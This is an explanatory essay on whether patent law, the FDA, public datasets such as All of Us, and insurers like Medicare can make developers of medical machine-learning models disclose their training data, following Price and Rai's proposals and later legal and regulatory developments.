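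Jacob Sherkow, another patent scholar, argued in 2017 that courts and the USPTO should consider facts that emerge after filing when they decide whether a patent enables its invention. Often nobody can tell that a result is irreproducible until others try to reproduce it, and readers learn nothing from a patent on such a result. His argument would clearly apply to a patent on a model that fails at every new hospital.

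The USPTO currently judges enablement by what an application contained when the inventor filed it. Price and Rai like the idea of continually updating patent disclosures, but Congress would have to give the agency new powers, and they call the option probably "a dead letter" because of the politics. They note that the USPTO might be more receptive if each update came with a fee.

### No deposit rule has followed

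When their essay came out, Price and Rai saw the USPTO's *Request for Comments on Patenting Artificial Intelligence Inventions* (2019) as a promising sign. The agency asked whether applicants should give more detail about deep-learning systems, whose internal weights change during training without human knowledge. It also asked how applicants could meet the enablement requirement, given that some AI systems behave unpredictably. The agency stressed that it had taken no position.

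The USPTO received about 200 comments on this request and a companion one. Rusnac writes in *Summary of USPTO Report on Public Views on Patenting AI Inventions* that most commenters who addressed disclosure saw no issues peculiar to AI, though some saw significant ones. Borella (2020), writing about the report on the blog Patent Docs, suggested that a patent might disclose enough if it explained the training technique so that others could repeat it with their own data.

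Borella's suggestion is the opposite of what Price and Rai want, partly because they disagree about what the invention is. If a developer claims a new way of training networks, a competitor can use it on any suitable data, and Borella's suggestion makes sense. But if the developer claims a particular trained model, a competitor who trains on other data will get a different model.

Engine Advocacy, which lobbies for start-ups, made a proposal closer to the essay's to the World Intellectual Property Organization, a United Nations agency. It argued that patent applicants should have to disclose a model's architecture, training and input data. Applicants could publish the data, place them in a public repository or describe them in detail. The last option would do less for science because a company would not have to hand over any records.

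The USPTO has not adopted a deposit rule for training data. Its main later statement on enablement, *Guidelines for Assessing Enablement in Utility Applications and Patents* (2024), applies to every field of technology and does not mention training data or deposits. The guidelines announce no major change in practice and do not have the force of law.

### *Amgen* and broad claims

The guidelines responded to *Amgen*, which did change the outlook for enablement, mainly for patents with broad claims. Amgen had patented antibodies that lower cholesterol by attaching to a protein called PCSK9 and blocking its effect. It listed the amino-acid sequences of 26 such antibodies but claimed every antibody that did the same job, potentially millions. It said scientists could find the rest by generating antibodies and testing which ones worked, or by changing a few amino acids in a known antibody and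 testing the result.

The Supreme Court held that these methods amounted to "two research assignments". It compared Amgen's claim to one by Samuel Morse, who had tried to patent all uses of electric current for printing messages at a distance, rather than the telegraph he had designed. A patent doesn't have to describe every member of a class, and it may require some reasonable experimentation, but "the more one claims, the more one must enable". Fraser (2023), in *Supreme Court rules invalid Amgen's patent on cholesterol-lowering drug*, observed that the standard is formally the same for claims to a whole class but will be much harder to meet.

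A machine-learning version of Amgen's claim might cover "any neural network that predicts knee pain from an X-ray". A patent that supported this claim with only one trained network and some advice to try other designs would be vulnerable under the same principle. Courts have already applied that principle outside biology. The USPTO guidelines cite a 2023 case about software for "augmented telepathic data", in which the claim covered more than 140 trillion possible versions and the Federal Circuit found that the patent enabled little of what it claimed.

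*Amgen* helps Price and Rai only indirectly. A developer whose broad claim fails can file a narrower one and may never have to reveal its data. Even a full deposit wouldn't save the knee-pain claim, because one dataset lets others reproduce only one of the networks that could perform the task. But after the decision, developers give up less by choosing a narrow product-by-process claim, since the broad alternative is less likely to survive. Whether that leads them to deposit data or avoid patents altogether depends on how much a narrow patent is worth to them.

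### Can developers patent models at all?

Enablement matters only if patent law covers the type of invention in question. Supreme Court decisions from 2012 to 2014 excluded many claims to laws of nature and abstract ideas, and medical machine learning claims could be rejected on either ground. Price and Rai acknowledge that this could deter developers from seeking patents. They cite law-firm data showing a grant rate of around 60% for AI-related health applications in 2013, which they consider relatively low, but the same data showed that companies kept filing more applications.

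The Federal Circuit made machine learning harder to patent in April 2025 with *Recentive v. Fox*. As Sheppard Mullin's *Not A Categorical Ban* explains, Recentive owned four patents on using machine learning to schedule television broadcasts, one of which allowed for any suitable machine-learning technique. The court held that applying generic machine learning to a new kind of data is not patentable without an improvement to the models. The law firm Greenberg Traurig notes that the court gave no credit for repeated training, because all machine learning works that way. But Crouch (2025) points out in *"Do it on AI" claims are Abstract Ideas* that the judges took some care to limit the holding and said that machine learning may still lead to patentable improvements.

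The USPTO has since moved in the applicants' favour. In September 2025, a review panel under its director, John Squires, reversed the rejection of an application in *Ex parte Desjardins*. The claims cover a way of training a model on one task and measuring which parameters matter most to that task, so that the model can learn another without forgetting the first. Crowell & Moring's *More Than Math* explains that the claims qualified because they improved how the model itself operates. The USPTO made the decision precedential that November, and in December told examiners how to apply it to improvements in learning models (USPTO, 2025). By February 2026, Bloomberg Government's *AI Patent Eligibility Has Shifted With One Machine-Learning Case* (2026) reported that AI inventions were getting their most favourable treatment on eligibility in years.

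The agency can grant patents more freely, but it can't make judges uphold them. *Recentive* remains precedent at the Federal Circuit, which hears the appeals, and the Supreme Court has shown little interest in intervening. Brachmann (2026) reports in *SCOTUS Denies Two Petitions Challenging Federal Circuit's Section 101 Analysis* that on 16 November 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear two challenges to the Federal Circuit's approach to eligibility for computer-related inventions.

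Together these decisions seem to give a company that invents a better training method more reason to seek a patent, and to explain the method in it. They seem to give less reason to a company that applies standard methods to an unusually good set of medical records, because *Recentive* gives no credit for new data alone. Price and Rai value the disclosure of training data most, so patent law now favors the developers whose disclosures would help field experts least. Eligibility has become easier to establish, but Wang, Churnet and Saffron, in *USPTO Guidance Expands High-Tech Patent Eligibility*, list disclosure among the requirements that remain unchanged.

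It is too early to test this with filing figures. US patent applications normally stay confidential for 18 months, so most of those that developers filed after the December 2025 guidance will not become public until mid-2027 or later.

### All of Us

Public funding avoids the need to persuade developers to share, because the government pays for the data and sets the terms from the start. Price and Rai's main example is All of Us, an NIH programme that set out to collect health data, including genome sequences, from at least one million Americans of varied ethnic and economic backgrounds. That breadth could help with the problem they raised about models trained on wealthy and homogeneous patients. They concede that only some of the data will come with the labels a given project needs, but researchers can add more.

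The programme has delivered a good part of this. Its February 2025 release covered more than 633,000 participants, with whole genome sequences for over 414,000. The data are widely accessible but not fully public. Anyone can look up summary statistics, but researchers who want individual records must work through an institution that has signed an agreement with the programme. They analyse the records on the programme's cloud platform and may not download them.

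Funding is now the main worry. The programme's budget fell from $541 million in fiscal year 2023 to $158 million in 2025, mainly because a ten-year fund that Congress created in 2016 supplied $419 million in 2023, its peak, but only $36 million in 2025. The fund's last scheduled instalment was $31 million, for fiscal 2026. Such a dataset loses value if nobody keeps tracking the participants' health, since many of the diseases that scientists want to predict take decades to develop.

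All of Us could partly help the pharmacologist in the breakfast example. It collects prescription records and survey answers about income, so she could look for the same pattern in other patients. But she still couldn't see the data behind the company's model or find out whether the company had made a mistake like the one with the lettering on the COVID-19 X-rays.

### Celera's genes

Evidence that open data produce more science comes from the sequencing of the human genome. The publicly funded Human Genome Project released its sequences immediately and discouraged its researchers from patenting genes. Celera, a private company, sequenced many of the same genes and restricted the use of its data. Price and Rai cite the economist Heidi Williams, who found in 2013 that the public data led to more subsequent research and more products than Celera's data did.

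Williams compared genes that Celera had sequenced first with genes that the public project sequenced over the same period, counting both later publications on links between genes and traits and the diagnostic tests available by 2009. This comparison could mislead if Celera's genes were less interesting to begin with, so she also followed individual genes over time to see whether research increased once the public project had sequenced them again and Celera's restrictions no longer mattered. Both comparisons suggested that the restrictions had reduced later research and product development by roughly 20 to 30%.

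That is a large effect for mild restrictions, which lasted about two years at most and let academics use Celera's data free of charge for non-commercial work, though companies had to negotiate a licence. A developer that keeps its training data secret indefinitely might do more harm. The public project could undo Celera's secrecy by sequencing the same genes, since a human gene is much the same whoever sequences it. Another team can't undo a developer's secrecy this way, because it can't collect a hospital's old X-rays without the hospital's help.

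Other differences make the result harder to apply to medical data. A gene sequence is useful to anyone who studies that gene, whereas a set of labelled X-rays may help answer only a few questions, and its flaws can mislead people who reuse it. Privacy restrictions on medical records would also slow researchers down, even if the developer wanted to share.

The greatest limit of Williams's result is that she measured only what happened to genes after they were sequenced, not whether Celera would have sequenced as many if it had expected to give the data away. Her result therefore strongly supports public datasets like All of Us, which taxpayers fund anyway, but offers much weaker support for making private developers disclose their data.

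In 2019, Williams and Bhaven Sampat found that patents on human genes had, on average, no important effect on later research, which gives some support to those who prefer the patent route. One possible reason for the contrast with Celera is that a gene patent discloses the sequence it covers. But current rules do not require someone who patents a machine-learning model to publish the training data.

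## Disclosure through the FDA and health insurers

Price and Rai want the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and health insurers to ask developers for disclosure. A developer can forgo a patent and keep its data secret, but in the United States it generally can't sell software that diagnoses disease from X-rays without going through the FDA. Many medical products also make little money unless insurers pay for them.

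Price and Rai read the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 as explicitly giving the FDA authority over software that makes or recommends clinical decisions when a doctor probably couldn't independently understand their scientific basis. They argue that the agency could use this authority to demand training data and source code for products that aren't transparent enough.

Rai, Sharma and Silcox (2020) explain in *Accountability, Secrecy, and Innovation in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Software*, a companion study to the essay, that the FDA already had broad power over medical devices and that the Act exempted certain software from it. Decision-support software can qualify for the exemption if doctors can independently review the basis for its recommendations. Software that analyses medical images can't qualify, so the lung, knee and retina models would be subject to FDA regulation even if experts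 understood them perfectly.

Another exemption covers administrative software, including software for "population health management". Developers and the FDA appear to have applied it to programs that pick out individual patients for extra care, which leaves some influential medical software outside FDA regulation.

### What developers tell the FDA

Rai and colleagues interviewed 26 people at 17 organisations, for 30 to 45 minutes each. The interviewees were venture capitalists, large and small developers, and health-care providers that might buy the software. All the investors and developers called training data a key competitive advantage, and most thought it mattered more than any other asset. They would share summary statistics but not the data, and all but one would withhold the data even from the FDA unless the agency required disclosure for market entry. One academic developer thought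 the FDA should see the data, because a model may rely on quirks of the original hospital's records that summary statistics would not show.

No developer knew of a case in which the FDA had asked for full training data, and several mentioned the agency's limited capacity. The providers weren't pressing for model details either. One said that even major health systems may lack staff who could use those details. Price and Rai cite this research when they state that the FDA had not been asking for training data or model code.

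Rai and colleagues also checked what the public could learn about four neural networks that read medical images. All four had gone through "de novo" review, which is for new kinds of devices and was then the most rigorous review the FDA had used for machine learning. The FDA described the training data in only one of its four summaries, the one for QuantX, which helps radiologists look for breast cancer in MRI scans. In that summary, the FDA warned that one of the performance studies had reused the training images.

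For IDx-DR, which checks photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease, the public documents described in detail a trial with 900 patients at ten primary-care sites, but they didn't describe the images used to train the network. The developer of OsteoDetect, which finds wrist fractures, had published a paper on a network trained with 34,990 X-rays, but Rai and colleagues couldn't tell whether this was the network the FDA had reviewed.

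Four devices is a small sample, but a later study of a much larger one supports the same conclusion. *Evaluating transparency in AI/ML model characteristics for FDA-reviewed medical devices* (2025) scored the public summaries of 1,012 devices on 17 items of information. The average score was 3.3, and more than 90% of the summaries omitted the source of the training data.

Rai's two publications recommend different remedies. In the study, she and her colleagues want to hold developers accountable without helping competitors copy their products. For the riskiest software, the FDA might demand the full training data and source code but keep them confidential, while the public would get summaries. That could help a regulator catch a bad model, but it would do very little for the pharmacologist in the breakfast example, who needs the records herself.

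### The Pre-Certification bargain

Price and Rai saw a better opportunity for disclosure in the Software Precertification Pilot Program, or Pre-Cert, which the FDA launched in 2017. The FDA's usual system works best for devices that rarely change, so it is a poor fit for machine learning. Under Pre-Cert, the agency would assess the company as well as its product. A company that was good at designing and testing software could bring products to market faster and update them often. In return, the FDA would continuously monitor how they performed in use.

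Price and Rai wanted to add a condition requiring the company to disclose, after a set period, its training data, the changes it had made to the algorithm in response to new data, and the product's performance. The FDA would already be monitoring the product, so enforcing this should take little extra work. The company could advertise its openness, or cite it in its defence if a patient sued. Price and Rai presumed that the FDA had the legal power to set such a condition because joining the programme was voluntary.

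The pilot ended in September 2022 without producing a permanent programme. FDA's *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022) describes several legal obstacles. The agency enrolled only nine companies because a federal paperwork law requires special approval to collect the same information from ten or more. It limited formal use of the new approach to de novo products, which left few products to test. Any special requirements it set for one of these products would also have applied to equivalent products from companies outside the pilot.

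The report also weakens Price and Rai's legal presumption. The FDA found that it could not require participants to provide information beyond what existing law required. Participants volunteered much more, but to the agency rather than the public. The FDA concluded that Pre-Cert was impractical under its current powers and that a new system would need legislation. *FDA acknowledges shortcomings of Pre-Cert pilot in report*, from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, mentions an expert who felt vindicated after warning the agency early on about its legal authority.

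### Easier updates with no duty to disclose

Congress did pass a narrower measure that December, giving the FDA explicit power to approve a developer's updates in advance through a "predetermined change control plan". The developer describes the changes it expects to make, such as retraining the model on images from another brand of scanner, and how it will test them. It can then make the changes covered by the plan without a new marketing application each time, as Brown and Szewczyk explain in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (2025). The current rules are in the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025).

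This weakened Price and Rai's bargain. Frequent updates were among the main benefits Pre-Cert offered, and developers can now make them without publishing any training data. The FDA could still offer a faster first approval, as Pre-Cert would have, but it has less to trade than it did in 2021.

The FDA has done more to encourage descriptions of data. In draft guidance of January 2025, it recommends that the labelling of an AI device describe the data used to develop it: their sources, the study sites, the number of samples, the patients' demographics and how experts decided on the correct answers. The FDA also recommends stating known limitations, such as training data that included only a few patients with a rare form of a disease. Labelling of this kind would be a large improvement on the four summaries that Rai and colleagues examined. However, the guidance is only a recommendation, covers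 descriptions and not the records themselves, and was still a draft in October 2026. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that finalising it is one of the agency's top priorities for the 2027 fiscal year.

The FDA has narrowed the range of software it reviews. On 6 January 2026 it replaced its 2022 guidance on the Cures Act exemption with a new version, *Clinical Decision Support Software*. ArentFox Schiff's *FDA Issues Updated Guidance on Low-Risk General Wellness Devices* notes that the agency will no longer enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. McDermott Will & Schulte's *FDA loosens the reins* (2026) describes a broader move towards letting digital health products reach the market without prior review.

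The exemption itself still gives developers some reason to disclose. The FDA suggests that they show doctors can independently review a recommendation by supplying a plain-language account of how they developed and validated the algorithm, according to the law firm Frier Levitt. The agency also treats software for urgent decisions as harder to review independently, because doctors have little time to check it. But Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026) notes that the FDA did not define "time-critical" or address AI. That leaves open a question Rai and colleagues raised about an earlier draft, which is whether an opaque model qualifies if a second program explains each of its recommendations.

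Generative AI may bring another form of confidential disclosure. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper asking for comments on how to regulate medical devices that use generative AI. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, stresses that the paper is not guidance and lists "foundation model device master files" among its topics. A master file lets one company give the FDA confidential information that other companies can rely on in their applications without seeing it. The maker of a large general model could use one to tell the FDA how the model was trained without telling hospitals or scientists.

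### A rule for medical-record software

A 2024 rule from the US health department went further than the FDA had. It required vendors of certified electronic health-record systems to give customers 31 kinds of information about the predictive tools they supplied, including how the developer had selected the training data, how well the data represented different groups of patients, and how often the developer would update the tool. The requirement took effect in January 2025.

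The rule applied whether or not the FDA regulated a tool, so it covered much of the software that the Cures Act exempts. That December the department proposed to drop the disclosures as part of a wider deregulation effort. The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) argues that removing them exposes a gap in oversight, because the FDA's work on monitoring AI after it reaches hospitals is still preliminary. Many generative tools now entering hospitals fall outside the FDA's jurisdiction.

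The rule was useful but limited for Price and Rai's purposes. A hospital could learn that a tool's developer had trained it on patients very different from the hospital's own, which is a good reason to test the tool before using it. Scientists who didn't work for a customer had no right to this information, and nobody got the underlying records.

### Can the FDA publish what it holds?

Collecting training data would help scientists only if the FDA could share them. The agency already holds large amounts of biological data from companies seeking drug approval. Price and Rai suggest that some of these data could be used to train new models. They also note that critics had long complained that the FDA withheld data even when the law allowed it to release them. The agency ran a pilot in which drug companies could voluntarily disclose trial data, but it ended in 2020.

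Jacob Sherkow and Christopher Scott doubt that the FDA will ever do much more. Writing about gene therapy manufacturing, they called a regime of maximum disclosure "purely imaginative" because the law bars the FDA from requiring companies to disclose confidential business information from clinical trials, and the agency is "culturally unwilling" anyway.

Others dispute the legal part. The Freedom of Information Act lets the FDA withhold confidential commercial information but doesn't require it to. The Trade Secrets Act is the harder obstacle, because it exposes government employees to criminal penalties for disclosing trade secrets. Rebecca Eisenberg, a law professor at Michigan, considers the statutory language behind the FDA's position on trial data ambiguous, and Rai has called that position "overly conservative". Christopher Morten and Amy Kapczynski made the fullest case for disclosure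 in *The Big Data Regulator, Rebooted* (2021), arguing that existing law lets the FDA share far more of its data on drugs and vaccines.

Even if they are right, their conclusion may not apply to machine learning. Trial data show whether a drug works, but a competitor that has them must still make the drug and usually overcome its patents. Training data are much of what a competitor needs to build a rival model, so a developer has a stronger claim that the data are a trade secret. A condition that developers accept voluntarily, as Price and Rai proposed for Pre-Cert, would avoid most of this dispute because a company can agree to release its own secrets.

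The FDA's culture has changed somewhat. In July 2025 it published more than 200 of the letters in which it tells drug companies why it won't approve a product as submitted. That September it released 89 more and promised to publish new ones promptly. For decades it had treated such letters as largely confidential. But the letters contain the FDA's own reasoning and concern drugs and biological products rather than software, and the agency removes trade secrets before publishing them. The releases weaken the claim that the FDA is unwilling to publish anything, but publishing these letters is very different from releasing a company's X-rays.

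### Insurers

Price and Rai think insurers and other payers, including public programmes, could get information that the FDA doesn't. Payers decide which technologies they will pay for, so they can attach conditions. The easiest arrangement would be for developers to show their data and methods to the payer's experts, who would check that the product works. This would protect developers' secrets, but Price and Rai acknowledge that it suits oversight better than science.

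Payers could instead refuse to pay unless developers opened their data, development practices and validation practices to the public or to qualified experts. Price and Rai say a payer might want this because academics would find faults at no cost to the payer, new knowledge might lead to useful products, and greater trust might speed the adoption of tools that save money. But they admit in a footnote that trust may also increase demand for expensive tools. American patients also often change insurers, so if one insurer pays for better knowledge, the savings may go to a competitor or the government.

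Payers could also publish their own data on how algorithms perform in practice. Scientists could use these data to find where a model's predictions go wrong and start investigating why, though the data wouldn't show how the developer trained the model. The data also have serious flaws, because patients' records are scattered among many providers, and doctors and hospitals have financial reasons to record some diagnoses and not others.

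Medicare, the federal programme that mainly covers people aged 65 and over, matters most because many private insurers follow its lead. The government might influence the whole market by changing Medicare's policy, but it can't do so by persuading one private insurer. In 2020 private insurers didn't look ready to lead. Rai and colleagues wanted to interview payers as a separate group but could not find enough major ones that knew much about this kind of software.

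So far, Medicare has paid for medical AI without requiring this kind of openness. In October 2020 it began making extra payments of up to $1,040 a case for ContaCT, a program that alerts specialists to possible strokes. ContaCT was one of the four devices that Rai and colleagues examined, and neither the FDA's summary nor the patent described its training data. Medicare judged the program on novelty, cost and clinical benefit, and did not require the developer to publish the training data to receive the payments. Medicare has let approved researchers use its billing records since long before the essay, but a bill typically records that a doctor used a program, not what the program predicted.

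Medicare also can't always make payment conditional on disclosure. It pays hospitals a fixed sum for most inpatient stays, whatever software they use, and extra payments like those for ContaCT are temporary exceptions. A hospital that buys a program such as WAVE to watch for unstable patients generally doesn't bill Medicare separately for it, so Medicare has no separate payment to attach a condition to.

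Outside medicine, Price and Rai suggest that car insurers could refuse to cover self-driving cars unless the makers disclosed data about their algorithms. Engineers might learn about traffic and road hazards from the data, as well as about the cars. Drivers might choose insurers that required less disclosure, although an insurer with better information could set more accurate prices and win customers. There is no federal car insurer comparable to Medicare, so the government would have to act less directly.

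### Would developers leave, or rivals free-ride?

If American disclosure rules were strict, other governments might compete for developers by offering weaker ones. Price and Rai answer that a rule tied to American sales applies wherever a company is based. This answer works well for FDA review and insurance, because both concern products that Americans use. A developer could still avoid disclosure by giving up the American market, but that would be expensive.

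Published data cross borders easily, so it is harder to stop companies in more secretive countries from free-riding on the data that American rivals disclose. Price and Rai expect this to worry American policymakers, given China's ambitions in machine learning. They suggest that openness might bring local benefits large enough to compensate, and point to research on clusters of innovative companies and how secrecy and employment agreements affect them. They leave the question for future work.

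Price and Rai could have said more about free-riding. A foreign company that wanted American customers would have to disclose its own data too, so it could keep a one-sided advantage only in other markets. Delaying disclosure, as they proposed for Pre-Cert, would also give the original developer a head start. And free-riding mainly harms companies, not science. If a laboratory in Shanghai used American data to discover that grapefruit interferes with a drug, patients in Ohio could avoid it too.
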